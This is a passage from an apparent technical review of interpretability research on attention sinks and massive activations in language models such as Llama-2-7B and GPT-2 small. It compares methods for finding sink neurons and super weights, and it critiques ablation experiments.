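where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation at BOS. They rank the neurons by this length and take the top few as candidates. Then they set the candidates' activations to zero, run the model again, and keep those whose removal substantially lowers the high norms. In Llama-2-7B this leaves two of the 11,008 neurons in layer 1, numbers 7890 and 10411.

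The ranking needs only one short run of the model and takes account of both the neuron's weights and how strongly it fires. Its main weakness is that it ignores direction. Two neurons could write long vectors that cancel each other, and both would rank highly although together they add nothing. A ranking that avoids this problem would use the change $\Delta$ in the first token's vector from the start of the layer to its end, and give each neuron the share

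$$\frac{c_j\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}$$

The shares of all the neurons and the attention block add up to 1. A neuron that writes at right angles to the change gets a share of zero, and one that writes against it gets a negative share. If neuron 7890 had a share of 0.9, little of the change would be left for neuron 10411 to account for.

The ranking can also miss neurons that produce a massive activation only together. If several hundred neurons each wrote a modest vector in the same direction, the sum could be massive, but no single neuron would stand out. The ranking would also miss a neuron in an earlier layer that writes little itself but makes a sink neuron fire. And because the ranking uses BOS alone, it can't distinguish a neuron that is specific to the first token from one that writes a long vector at every token. Telling them apart requires checking the neuron's activation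 elsewhere in the text.

### What the ablation measured

For the ablation in Llama-2-7B, Yona and colleagues used 1,200 repeats of the tokens "Another", "one", "bit", "es", "the" and "dust", apparently with a separate sequence for each. Repeated tokens are a useful test because, after enough repeats (about 1,000 in this model), they activate the same neurons as the first token.

BOS and repeated tokens that have turned into sinks have very high norms, which fall substantially when the sink neurons are set to zero. The paper plots the norms but does not give the size of the fall in numbers. Three of the six tokens also provide no evidence about repetition, since Yona and colleagues note elsewhere that repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" doesn't create a sink in Llama-2.

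Zero ablation suits this test better than mean ablation, which would leave a sink neuron's nearly constant contribution at BOS in place.

However, the ablation experiment measured only the norm. The paper's attention plots come from the unmodified model, so they show that repeated tokens attract attention, but not that ablating the neurons stops this. A fall in the norm is also a weak result by itself, because the vector that leaves layer 1 is a sum and the procedure deletes the longest vectors in it. Unless other vectors were cancelling them, the total has to shrink.

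The size of the fall would not settle the question either, because a layer norm rescales the vector before it reaches any attention head. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations average 2,557 and −1,507, which give the vector a length of 2,968 if the small entries are ignored. The table compares two ways an ablation could shrink this vector.

| | Values after ablation | Fall in norm | Change in direction |
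|---|---|---|---|
| Both values lose three quarters | 639 and −377 | 75% | none |
| Only the larger value loses three quarters | 639 and −1,507 | 45% | about 37 degrees |

In the first case, the norm collapses, but the layer norm restores the vector's length and the heads compute almost the same key as before. In the second case, the norm falls less, but the key may change a lot. Showing that the neurons cause the sink requires measuring how much attention the first token receives with and without them.

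It is also unclear how much each neuron contributes, since the ablation seems to have removed both together. Yona and colleagues' proposed repair for the repetition failure suggests that 7890 matters more, at least at repeated tokens. The repair copies the value of 7890's up-projection, one of the two factors that make up its activation, from the second token to every later token. Neuron 10411 can still fire. In their examples the model no longer drifts into unrelated text, and its scores on five standard benchmarks change by at most one percentage point. But the repair deliberately leaves 7890's activation at the first token unchanged, so it doesn't test what the neuron does there.

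### Looking for unusually large weights

Li and colleagues start by computing the norms of two sets of input weights, $w_{gate}$ and $w_{up}$, for each neuron in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B. A small group, the "super neurons", has much larger norms than the rest. They study neuron 7890 as an example.

Large input weights only mean that a neuron would react strongly to the right input, so Li and colleagues check when neuron 7890 reacts. At each position in a text, they measure how well the normalised residual vector lines up with $w_{gate}$, which determines whether the gate opens, and how large its product with $w_{up}$ is. Both are high at the first token. At later tokens, either the vector lines up poorly with $w_{gate}$ or its product with $w_{up}$ is negligible, so the neuron writes very little.

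Finally, they look at the neuron's output weights. A few are large and most are close to zero, so nearly all of the neuron's output goes to a few dimensions. One of these is dimension 2533, which is also one of the two dimensions where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations.

Neuron 7890 may not be quite as selective as this suggests. Sun, Chen and colleagues also found massive activations in the same two dimensions at the first full stop or line break, and 7890 is the obvious candidate for writing them. Recording its activation at the first full stop of many texts would show whether it fires there. If it does, it is still a sink neuron, because that full stop also attracts a lot of attention in Llama-2-7B.

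The weight search can be run without any text, but it would miss a neuron that has ordinary weights and lines up very well with the first token's vector. It would also pick out neurons with large weights that rarely fire, so the second step is necessary. Li and colleagues changed the attention mask and the variance of token vectors, but did not remove neuron 7890. Their evidence shows when the neuron fires and where it writes, but not that the sink depends on it.

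There is also a technical problem with using $w_{up}$. In a gated neuron, one can multiply $w_{up}$ by any number $c$ and divide $w_{down}$ by the same number without changing what the neuron does:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(c\,w_{up}\cdot x)\,\frac{w_{down}}{c} = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{up}\cdot x)\,w_{down}$$

Two neurons that behave identically can therefore have very different norms in $w_{up}$. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which pushes $w_{up}$ and $w_{down}$ towards equal length. This makes the norm less arbitrary, but the product $\lVert w_{up}\rVert\,\lVert w_{down}\rVert$ would be safer to compare because $c$ cancels out of it.

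*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* uses weights differently. It reports that a singular direction of a layer, roughly a direction that the layer amplifies especially strongly, predicts the sudden jump in a token's norm. Because such a direction can combine the output of many neurons, it could reveal a jump that no single neuron produces, but finding the neurons involved would take further work.

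### A single weight in the same place

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, came to the same neuron from research on compressing models. They were looking for individual weights that a model cannot do without, and their method follows from how a feed-forward block produces its output. Let $X_k$ be the activation of neuron $k$ at some token, and $W_{jk}$ the weight that connects this neuron to dimension $j$ of the residual stream. The block adds to dimension $j$ the sum

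$$Y_j = \sum_k X_k\,W_{jk}$$

If neuron $k$ has an exceptionally large activation $X_k$ and an exceptionally large weight $W_{jk}$ to dimension $j$, their product dominates the sum that gives $Y_j$, so $Y_j \approx X_k W_{jk}$. Yu and colleagues therefore run the model on one prompt, record the largest activation and the largest output value in each layer, and look for a layer where both are far above normal. The positions of these two values give $k$ and $j$. They set $W_{jk}$ to zero and repeat the search until the extreme values have mostly gone.

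In Llama-2-7B, the search finds one weight, in layer 1 at row 2533 and column 7890. It connects neuron 7890 to dimension 2533 of the residual stream. The residual stream has only 4,096 dimensions, so 7890 must be the neuron. The layer number also matches, because the published coordinates index directly into the model's code, where the first layer is 0.

Yu and colleagues give the most detail about the effects of removing such a weight for Llama-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B. The weight belongs to a different neuron in Llama-7B.

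| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity (WikiText-2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Removing this one weight does far more damage than removing 7,000 others, some of which are larger. It also reduces the massive activation by 75%.

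The last row shows why the damage from removing a sink neuron is hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the massive activation by hand in the layer where it first appears. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity remained terrible. The weight must therefore have other effects, perhaps through smaller contributions at other tokens, since it connects the neuron to the same dimension at every token. If removing a sink neuron at every token breaks a model, the loss of the attention sink may be only part of the reason. Removing the neuron at the first token alone would be a cleaner test.

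### How far the searches agree

In Llama-2-7B, all of these searches lead to neuron 7890 in layer 1.

| Search | What it needs | What it finds in layer 1 | What it removes | What it measures after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | A run on BOS, then ablations | Neurons 7890 and 10411 | The neurons | Norm |
| Li and colleagues | Weights, then a run to see when the neuron fires | A small group that includes 7890 | Nothing | Nothing |
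| Yu and colleagues | A run on one prompt | The weight from 7890 to dimension 2533 | The weight | Size of the activation and prediction quality (in Llama-7B) |

This agreement is good evidence that neuron 7890 writes a massive activation, but the searches are not fully independent. Yona and colleagues look for neurons with a long output vector, and Yu and colleagues look for a large activation multiplied by a large weight. If one weight accounts for most of the length of a neuron's output vector, both methods will find it. The weight-norm search adds more evidence because it uses the input weights instead. But Li and colleagues cite Yona and colleagues' earlier paper, and may have known which neuron to look at.

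Yona and colleagues list neuron 10411 as a sink neuron, but Yu and colleagues find no critical weight attached to it. The neuron might spread its output over several dimensions, so that no single weight stands out. This model has massive activations in dimensions 2533 and 1415, and the single weight from neuron 7890 to dimension 2533 can't explain those in 1415. Neuron 10411 might contribute to them, but neuron 7890 might too, through another of its large output weights. One run of the model would be enough to compare $a_j w_{down,j}$ in dimension 1415 for the two neurons.

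### Why a large weight norm is not enough

Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons in GPT2-medium-a before the term "sink neuron" existed. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so they reasoned that a neuron with large weights must be useful enough to outweigh the penalty, and they looked at the neurons with the largest norms. Most of these fired on BOS. They called them "relatively uninteresting" and moved on to other neurons.

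Given the work on Llama, these BOS neurons look like good candidates for sink neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues did not remove them to see whether attention to BOS falls. At least one neuron on their list, L23.945, can't be a sink neuron. It has the 15th largest norm, but it is in the last layer, so there is no later attention block for it to affect. It is an entropy neuron that makes the model's prediction less certain. Another neuron with a large norm, L22.2882, writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the prediction more certain.

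Single weights show the same problem. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) replicated the work of Yu and colleagues and confirmed that deleting the published weights is catastrophic. It also found that a large magnitude is not enough to identify such a weight, and that the outlying activations in each model family also matter.

A neuron in an early layer may have large weights and fire at BOS without raising attention to BOS. Its output there can reach later tokens only through attention, by changing the keys or values that heads compute from the BOS vector. It can attract attention by changing a key. If it changes only a value, it alters what a head outputs when attending to BOS, but not how much the head attends to it. For instance, it could shrink that output and so help the head stay idle. The neuron might also affect only the model's prediction of the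 first word after BOS. One could distinguish these possibilities for the BOS neurons in GPT-2 medium by removing them at BOS and measuring each later head's key, value and attention there.

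## Tracing what sets the neurons off and how attention follows

By the time neuron 7890 runs, in layer 1 of Llama-2-7B, the first token has passed through two attention blocks and one feed-forward block. Something in those blocks must make its vector different from those of later tokens. The first token doesn't have to be BOS, which could stand out because it has its own embedding. Sun and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary in first place, and 31,887 produced massive activations there. The same tokens rarely do so later in a text. As Li and colleagues point out, feed-forward blocks and normalisation treat every position alike. The difference must therefore start in attention, where the first token can attend only to itself.

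### How attention marks the first token

Yona and colleagues found that after the first attention block in Llama-2-7B, a flat boundary separates first tokens from later ones. The gate weights of neuron 912 in layer 0, which come from ordinary training, define such a boundary and separate the two groups perfectly. A boundary fitted to the points would mean little on its own, because in 4,096 dimensions one can nearly always find a flat boundary between two modest sets of points.

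They propose that queries and keys in the first layer's heads are nearly at right angles, arranged so that each token attends more to other tokens than to itself. A later token therefore receives mostly the values of other tokens, while the first token can attend only to itself and receives its own value. On this account, the block detects whether a token has only itself to attend to, rather than its position in the text.

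Neuron 912 is in the layer before, so it is not a sink neuron. Yona and colleagues did not test whether neuron 7890 still fires when neuron 912 is removed, so 7890 may rely on some other trace of the same difference. They also report that, of the models they studied, only Llama 2 showed this first-layer behaviour.

Li and colleagues start from the averaging that attention performs. Suppose the values at different tokens vary independently around a common mean, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a head's output at token $d$ is then

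$$\mathrm{Var}(o_d) = \sigma^2 \sum_{s \le d} A_{ds}^2$$

The first token has a single attention weight of 1, so its variance stays at $\sigma^2$. A token that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions has a variance of $\sigma^2/10$. Li and colleagues measured this effect in Llama-2-7B by running the model on sequences of random tokens, computing the variance of each dimension across sequences in layer 1, and averaging over dimensions. The variance was by far the highest at the first token and dropped sharply over the next few positions.

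The first token still stands out after the output projection, the matrix $W_O$ that carries the heads' results back to the residual stream. Li and colleagues ranked the matrix's input dimensions by the size of their weights and by how much the first token varies in them. The mean rank correlation was 0.32, which means that a random pair of dimensions has the same order in both rankings about 66% of the time. The projection thus gives somewhat more weight to the dimensions where the first token varies most.

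High variance can't itself trigger neuron 7890, however, because variance is measured across many texts and the neuron receives one vector at a time. The neuron fires even when every text starts with BOS and the variance at the first position is therefore exactly zero, which is why Li and colleagues had to use random tokens. High variance is a sign that the first token's vector has not been averaged and so tends to lie further from the mean. The neuron still responds to a direction, so nearly every possible first token must have a large component along it.

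Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, similarly object that the variance account doesn't explain how the model uses the difference. They offer a third version, in which the first token's attention output is unmixed, slightly longer than usual and stable in direction, and feed-forward blocks detect and amplify it. Length alone would be a poor signal because it barely separates the first two tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the average length of the first attention block's output is 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at index 64. Direction looks more useful, since first tokens already formed a cluster in the up-projection of the layer-0 feed-forward block once the output of one layer-0 head was subtracted.

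Li and colleagues explain why the first token differs from the others, and Yona and colleagues show one direction along which a model could pick it out, but neither account covers every model. When Peng and colleagues removed BOS from Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink (at least 0.3 of attention) fell from 93.7% to 89.4%, but from layer 2 onwards it stayed at about 95%. The BOS embedding therefore matters in that model only in the first two layers. In Mistral-7B-v0.3 the share fell from 87.5% to 1.9%, so that model depends on BOS itself.

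### Making a middle token look like the first

In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues turned the token at index 10 into a sink by masking its attention to earlier tokens. This shows that isolating a token is enough to create a sink in these models. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because the mask both isolates the token and prevents it from being averaged with others.

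Their second experiment leaves the mask unchanged and alters the attention output $o$ at index 10. With $\mu$ as the average output over many random tokens, they replaced $o$ with

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

As $\lambda$ grew, the token became a dominant sink, but scaling the whole vector to $\lambda o$ produced no sink. They conclude that the effect depends on variance rather than the norm.

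The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. Across many texts, $\lambda o$ has the same variance as $o'$, because both multiply each text's deviation from the mean by $\lambda$. They differ only in that the control, $\lambda o$, also multiplies the mean by $\lambda$. A two-dimensional example with $\mu = (3, 0)$ and $\lambda = 10$ shows the effect of scaling the mean.

| | Vector | Length | Angle from the mean |
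|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged output | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 18° |
| Deviation amplified | (3, 10) | 10.4 | 73° |
| Whole vector scaled | (30, 10) | 31.6 | 18° |

Amplifying the deviation turns the vector away from the mean, while scaling the whole vector only makes it longer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that direction matters, as we would expect if a neuron after a normalisation step sets off the sink. It also makes the variance account more similar to that of Yona and colleagues.

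The size of the change is another reason for caution. For Llama-3-8B, Li and colleagues report a comparison with $\lambda = 30$, a 30-fold amplification. If the token at index 10 averaged eleven independent values evenly, a factor of $\sqrt{11}$, or about 3.3, would restore the spread it had lost. The comparison shows that a strong amplification creates a sink, but not that the natural difference would be large enough to create one.

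Without any intervention, full stops and line breaks are almost as isolated as a first token. According to Sun and colleagues, the embeddings of these tokens lie close to the direction that the normalisation's learned multipliers enlarge most, so their vectors enter the early attention blocks with unusually high magnitudes. In several heads, the tokens then attend mostly to themselves, whatever comes before them. This isolation would explain why Llama-2-7B also has massive activations at the first full stop or line break.

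### Repeated tokens as a natural test

Repeating one word many times tests both accounts without changing the model. Yona and colleagues prove that as the number of repeats grows, the vector of the last repeat approaches the vector that the same token would have if it were the only token in the text.

The reason is easiest to follow in the first layer. Llama marks position only in queries and keys, so every repeat has the same value $v$. If a head gives the tokens before the run a combined weight $w$, with average value $\bar v$, its weighted sum is

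$$(1 - w)\,v + w\,\bar v$$

For a lone token, the sum is exactly $v$. The theorem assumes bounded attention scores, so the share of attention on a fixed number of earlier tokens shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer. Suppose that BOS is the only earlier token and that its softmax term is 100 times as large as each repeat's. BOS then gets 91% of the attention after 10 repeats, 9% after 1,000 and 1% after 10,000. As $w$ approaches zero, the sum approaches $v$. Yona and colleagues extend the argument through the later layers.

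They also checked the first step in Llama 2, comparing the first attention block's output for a single token without BOS with its output for the same token repeated up to 500 times after BOS and a short prefix. The two outputs visibly converged for "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla".

A late repeat therefore reaches layer 1 with nearly the same vector as a first token, and the same sink neurons activate strongly. The repeats then become attention sinks, and the model drifts into unrelated text. The repair described earlier, which acts on neuron 7890, provides the evidence that these neurons cause the drift.

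Both accounts predict this. A head that normally gives more weight to other tokens has only copies of the current one to attend to, so its output is the same as it would be for a single token. And as Li and colleagues note, averaging identical values doesn't reduce their variance, because the average of a thousand copies of $v$ is still $v$.

If the input is one token repeated, with nothing before it, the two sums are equal at every position, not just in the limit. Every token then has the same vector as the first token in every layer. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the sink disappears from Llama and Mistral models on such inputs.

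Repeating the tokens "Another", "bit" and "dust" created no sink in Llama 2, which is harder to explain. The runs were probably too short. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and if a head attends strongly to the earlier tokens, it may take far more repeats before those tokens lose their share of attention. The three repeated tokens might instead fail to set off the neurons even when they come first, but that seems unlikely, because the 113 exceptions that Sun and colleagues found in this vocabulary were mostly rare characters from little-used scripts.

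### From a modest difference to a huge value

The first token's attention output differs only modestly from that of its neighbours, yet the resulting activation is thousands of times larger than a typical value. Sun and colleagues explain the jump by the form of the gated neuron. At tokens with massive activations in Llama-2-7B, the SiLU function leaves its input almost unchanged, and the neurons responsible have gate and up-projection weights that point in nearly the same direction. If $w_{up} = c\,w_{gate}$, the activation becomes

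$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{gate}\cdot x)\,(w_{up}\cdot x) \approx c\,(w_{gate}\cdot x)^2$$

If we ignore the learned multipliers, the normalised vector $x$ has about the same length at every token, so the activation depends on the square of the cosine between $x$ and the weights. A token with a cosine of 0.6 produces 36 times the activation of a token with a cosine of 0.1. Large weights increase the activation further, which fits the exceptional norms that Li and colleagues found for neuron 7890.

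The squared form also helps explain why the massive dimensions rise together and keep nearly fixed proportions. Sun and colleagues wrote the block's output in each massive dimension as a quadratic function of $x$ and found that nearly the same input direction dominates all of these functions. A token that aligns with this direction therefore activates every massive dimension at once.

### From a huge value to a fixed key

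Before the huge value reaches the next attention block, Llama's normalisation step divides the vector $h$ by its length, multiplies it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and applies learned multipliers. With four dimensions and without the learned multipliers, this step gives the following results.

| Vector before normalisation | Vector after normalisation |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
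| (100, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) |
| (100, −3, 2, 5) | (2, −0.06, 0.04, 0.10) |
| (1000, 1, 1, 1) | (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002) |

When a vector has one very large entry, normalisation shrinks all the others, so vectors that differ only in their small entries come out almost the same. For example, the cosine similarity between (100, 1, 1, 1) and (100, −3, 2, 5) is 0.998. Normalisation therefore leaves little of the first token's identity, whatever the token was.

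If a head's key matrix $W_K$ has one row for each dimension of the residual stream, the key is the sum of all the rows, each multiplied by the matching entry of the normalised vector. For (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), that is twice the first row plus a small remainder. Li and colleagues write the general case, for a massive value in dimension $c$, as

$$k_1 \approx \pm\sqrt{d}\,(W_K)_{c}$$

where $(W_K)_c$ is row $c$, with the learned multiplier merged into it. The key is then almost a constant of the head, fixed by training and independent of the text.

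In layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, the normalised first-token vector has a magnitude of 1.2568 in dimension 2533, 263 times the average of 0.0048 in the other dimensions. Without the learned multiplier, the large entry would be close to 64, the square root of the number of dimensions (4,096), so the multiplier must be about 0.02. This fits the earlier finding that the first token's keys are short and attract attention through their direction.

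However, an average over thousands of dimensions can hide a second dimension with a large value. This model has two massive values, and before the multipliers are applied, the smaller averages 59% of the larger. If both remain large afterwards, the key combines two rows of $W_K$ and lies about 30 degrees away from what one row would predict, assuming the rows have equal length and are at right angles. It may be safer to say, as Sun and colleagues do, that first-token keys lie within the span of a few rows, usually in one or two dimensions.

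The arithmetic also implies that, beyond a certain point, a larger activation barely changes the normalised vector, as when it goes from 100 to 1,000 in the example. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. Later blocks cannot easily change the vector's direction either, because the values they add in the massive dimensions are roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The direction persists until blocks near the end of the model cancel it.

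### Why queries match the key

A fixed key creates a sink only if the queries point towards it. For each head in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues measured the cosine between the main direction of the query matrix and the first token's key. In heads with a high cosine, the product of query and key was positive for nearly every token.

This shows that some heads favor the first token whatever the text, but a sink also requires the first token's score to exceed those of other tokens. Sun and colleagues made that comparison for two representative heads, using a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances. Queries lay closer to the first token's key than to other keys in the head with a sink, and about equally far from both in the head without one.

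Their training experiments give better support. They kept the total size of the attention block constant and divided it into heads of different sizes. Only 11.0% of heads had a sink when each head had 8 dimensions, compared with 46.0% at 128 and 52.1% at 256. Larger heads have more room to keep the first token's key apart from the others, as the geometric explanation requires. But head size affects much else in a model, so the experiment doesn't isolate this step.

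### The single-layer account and the softmax

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace the sink to the single layer where massive activations first appear. In Qwen3-4B they call this layer 7, which seems to mean the seventh layer, since Sun and colleagues locate the jump in activations in the seventh layer of the related Qwen3-8B. In earlier layers, the normalisation before the feed-forward block produces vectors of similar size for the first token and later tokens. In the seventh layer, it produces a much larger vector for the first token, concentrated in the dimensions with the largest learned multipliers, and the feed-forward block then amplifies this vector.

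From there on, the first token's vector keeps nearly the same direction across layers and inputs, which Shi and colleagues call rigidity. Qwen3-4B has no BOS token, so a fixed embedding cannot explain this rigidity. When they removed the layer's normalisation step, the massive activation was smaller but persisted. When they removed the feed-forward block, it still appeared in the middle layers and then faded.

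The second result is hard to explain if one layer has the main role, because another part of the model must have produced the activation that still appeared. Sun and colleagues also find that the values in Qwen2.5-7B come from two feed-forward blocks in neighbouring layers, whereas Shi and colleagues name a single layer.

Shi and colleagues then argue that sinks result from this collapse of the first token's representation and are not an artifact of the softmax. However, their own attention maps already show the sink in the seventh layer, whose attention block runs before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activation. They reply that the first token's direction had become rigid before then, but if so, the massive activation cannot have caused that early sink.

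Explanations based on the softmax and the account by Shi and colleagues can both be right, because the former address why training favours a sink and the latter describes how a trained model produces one.

An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the softmax matters. They trained models with 152 million parameters and replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, whose weights don't have to sum to one. The first token then attracted much less attention, and no single dimension dominated its vector. The sigmoid removes the need for a sink, but it also removes the averaging that sets the first token apart, so the result fits both the do-nothing account and the variance account. Their other remedy, which normalises each head's output and keeps the softmax, is also ambiguous, because a head whose output always has the same length can't shrink that output by attending to the first token.

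Shi and colleagues' most direct evidence comes from changing the first token's input to attention. From the layer of the jump onwards, they set the dimensions with the largest learned multipliers to zero. The sink weakened but did not disappear, and with a tenth of the dimensions removed, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 64.4% to 64.9%. When they instead removed the dimensions with the largest values, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 86.7% to 29.1%. The change affects both the first token's key and its value, so the benchmark results don't show which one matters.

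### Which links have experimental support

For Llama-2-7B, the evidence for the steps from isolation to the sink is uneven.

| Step | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Isolation in attention leads to a sink | Intervention: the changed mask |
| A changed direction of the attention output leads to a sink | Intervention: the amplified deviation |
| The first token's vector makes neuron 7890 fire | Correlation: the neuron fires where the vector matches its weights |
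| The sink neurons produce the high norm | Intervention: zero ablation |
| The massive value fixes the key | Arithmetic, supported by the 263-to-1 ratio |
| The key attracts attention | Correlation: the queries of some heads align with it |

In the interventions at the top of the table, Li and colleagues changed the attention computation and measured attention in later layers, but did not report whether neuron 7890 fired at index 10. Yona and colleagues ablated the neuron and measured the norm, but not attention. One more run could connect these results, with the token at index 10 masked and neuron 7890 set to zero at that token only. If the new sink still appeared, the neuron would not be necessary for it.

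*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the whole sequence, in Llama-3.2-1B. The experiment changes dimension 894 of the first token's vector as it enters the feed-forward block that produces the massive activations. The value is normally 8.81, and the first token receives 89% of the attention in the next block. When the value is −7.5 or below, the massive activations disappear and that share drops to about 46%.

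This is good evidence that the input to the feed-forward block controls both the massive activations and much of the sink. But the share stays near 89% for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero, so the neurons don't need the normal value of 8.81 to activate. A strongly negative value blocks them. Since 46% is still a large share for one token, something other than the massive activations must also draw attention to it, at least in that block.

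The order in which the two phenomena appear supports the same conclusion but doesn't prove it. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compares the layer where the largest value at BOS jumps with the layer where attention to BOS jumps. The massive activation appears two layers before the jump in attention in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. The paper also describes an intervention that holds the three massive dimensions at zero or at their median throughout the model, with random dimensions as a control. It concludes that the mechanism depends on the architecture. GPT-2 is a clear example, because Ran-Milo and colleagues trace its sink to the vector for the first position and the query bias, neither of which Llama 2 has.

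## Ruling out causes other than a single neuron

A neuron can fire at the right token, write in the right direction and lower attention to the first token when it is removed, but still be only a small part of the reason for that attention. GPT-2 small is a good case to study because Ran-Milo and colleagues traced much of its sink to a bias in the queries, the way the first feed-forward block transforms the first position's vector, and three columns of the key matrices, none of which is a single neuron. When reporting their results, this section follows their paper in counting layers and positions from 1.

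### The four terms of an attention score

Let $x_d$ be the normalised residual vector at a later token and $x_s$ the one at the token it attends to. With GPT-2's query and key biases written out, the score (before scaling) is

$$(W_Qx_d+b_Q)\cdot(W_Kx_s+b_K) = (W_Qx_d)\cdot(W_Kx_s) + (W_Qx_d)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_Kx_s) + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

Two of the four terms, $(W_Qx_d)\cdot b_K$ and $b_Q\cdot b_K$, do not contain $x_s$, so the softmax cancels them. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023) prove in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* that removing the key bias therefore leaves the attention block's output unchanged.

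In *The Curious Case of the BOS Token*, Dial (2025) found a head in GPT-2 small where most queries have a negative product with the BOS key. The product was negative only when he included the key bias. That bias lowers every other token's score by the same amount, which doesn't change where the head attends, so you can't tell from the negative sign whether the head avoids BOS.

The term $(W_Qx_d)\cdot(W_Kx_s)$ depends on both tokens, and a deactivation neuron affects attention through this term by changing $x_d$. The remaining query-bias term, $b_Q\cdot(W_Kx_s)$, gives each token $s$ the same bonus or penalty whichever later token attends to it. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) had already described this term as attention that depends only on the content of the key. In GPT-2 small, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the bonus is far larger at the first position than anywhere else, across heads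 in most of the deeper layers.

### How the first position gets its bonus

The bonus is easier to follow as a product of two vectors in the residual stream:

$$b_Q\cdot(W_Kx_s) = u\cdot x_s, \qquad u = W_K^{\top}b_Q$$

Each of the 768 entries of $u$ measures how strongly the head's bonus responds to one dimension of $x_s$. A token gets a large bonus if its vector has large values, with matching signs, in the dimensions where $u$ is large. For instance, a value of 20 in a dimension where $u$ is 0.3 adds 6 to the score, while a value of 1 where $u$ is 0.03 adds 0.03.

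To see what the first feed-forward block makes of $p_i$, GPT-2's learned vector for position $i$, Ran-Milo and colleagues pass it through the block without any token:

$$P_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}(p_i)$$

$P_i$ is called the effective positional encoding. For the first position, nearly all of its entries are close to zero, but those in dimensions 138, 378 and 447 are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The large entries of $u$ are in the same three dimensions in almost every layer.

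The match also appears in the keys. The key that a head computes from $P_1$ points in much the same direction as the head's query bias, while the keys from all other positions tend to point away from it. The query bias therefore raises the first position's attention score and tends to lower the others.

$P_i$ is an approximation, because the feed-forward block also receives the token's embedding and isn't linear. Ran-Milo and colleagues checked it by running the block on real tokens with and without the positional vector and comparing the difference with $P_i$. At the first position, the cosine similarity was above 0.99. When they included the first layer's attention and normalisation, the median similarity fell to 0.76, so $P_1$ approximates the feed-forward block much better than the whole layer.

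### Ten conditions

To test the explanation, Ran-Milo and colleagues changed the model while it processed 300 texts, 100 each from the datasets SST-2 (film-review sentences), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). They cut every text to 40 tokens. They then measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of a text give to position 1, over all heads in layers 4 to 11 of the model's 12.

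| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to position 1 | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.563 | 100% |
| Query biases set to zero | 0.251 | 45% |
| First positional vector replaced with the second | 0.017 | 3% |
| Processed positional signals of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.035 | 6% |
| Raw positional vectors of positions 1 and 2 swapped | 0.557 | 99% |
| BOS embedding set to zero | 0.561 | almost 100% |
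| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 | 50% |
| All positional vectors removed | 0.099 | 18% |
| Three key-matrix columns at dimensions 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 | 65% |
| Three random key-matrix columns set to zero | 0.563 | 100% |

If every token in the second half spread its attention evenly, there would be no sink, and position 1 would receive 0.034 on average. By this measure, swapping the processed signals removes the sink completely, and replacing the first positional vector lowers attention to position 1 below the even share. Without query biases, position 1 still gets about seven times the even share.

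The clearest result is that the attention sink depends on position rather than token identity. Deleting everything that marks the token as BOS does not affect the sink, but changing only the token's positional vector removes it.

The comparison between the two swaps is less conclusive than it looks. Both act on the output $m$ of the first feed-forward block. The procedure measures how much of $m_1$ lies along the first position's direction $\hat u_1$, takes that part out, and puts the same amount back along the second position's direction:

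$$m_1 \leftarrow m_1 - \alpha\,\hat u_1 + \alpha\,\hat u_2, \qquad \alpha = m_1\cdot\hat u_1$$

Position 2 gets the mirror-image change, with the same $\alpha$. The direction $\hat u_1$ is that of $P_1$ for the processed signal and $p_1$ for the raw signal. But $\alpha$ differs between the processed and raw swaps. Since $P_1$ contains the massive values, the processed swap probably moves a very large vector, while the raw swap may move a small one. The raw swap could have failed to disturb the sink because it changed so little. Moving a random direction by the same large $\alpha$ would be a better control.

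The losses in the table also can't be read as shares of the cause, because three of them alone add up to about 200%. Removing the query biases reduces the attention by 55%, skipping the feed-forward blocks reduces it by 50%, and replacing the first positional vector reduces it by 97%. The bonus is a product, so it needs both a large value in $x_1$ and a large entry of $u$ in the same dimension, and removing either one destroys it. Similarly, a neuron whose removal halved the sink would be one necessary part among several, so crediting it with half the effect would be wrong.

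### What this means for single neurons

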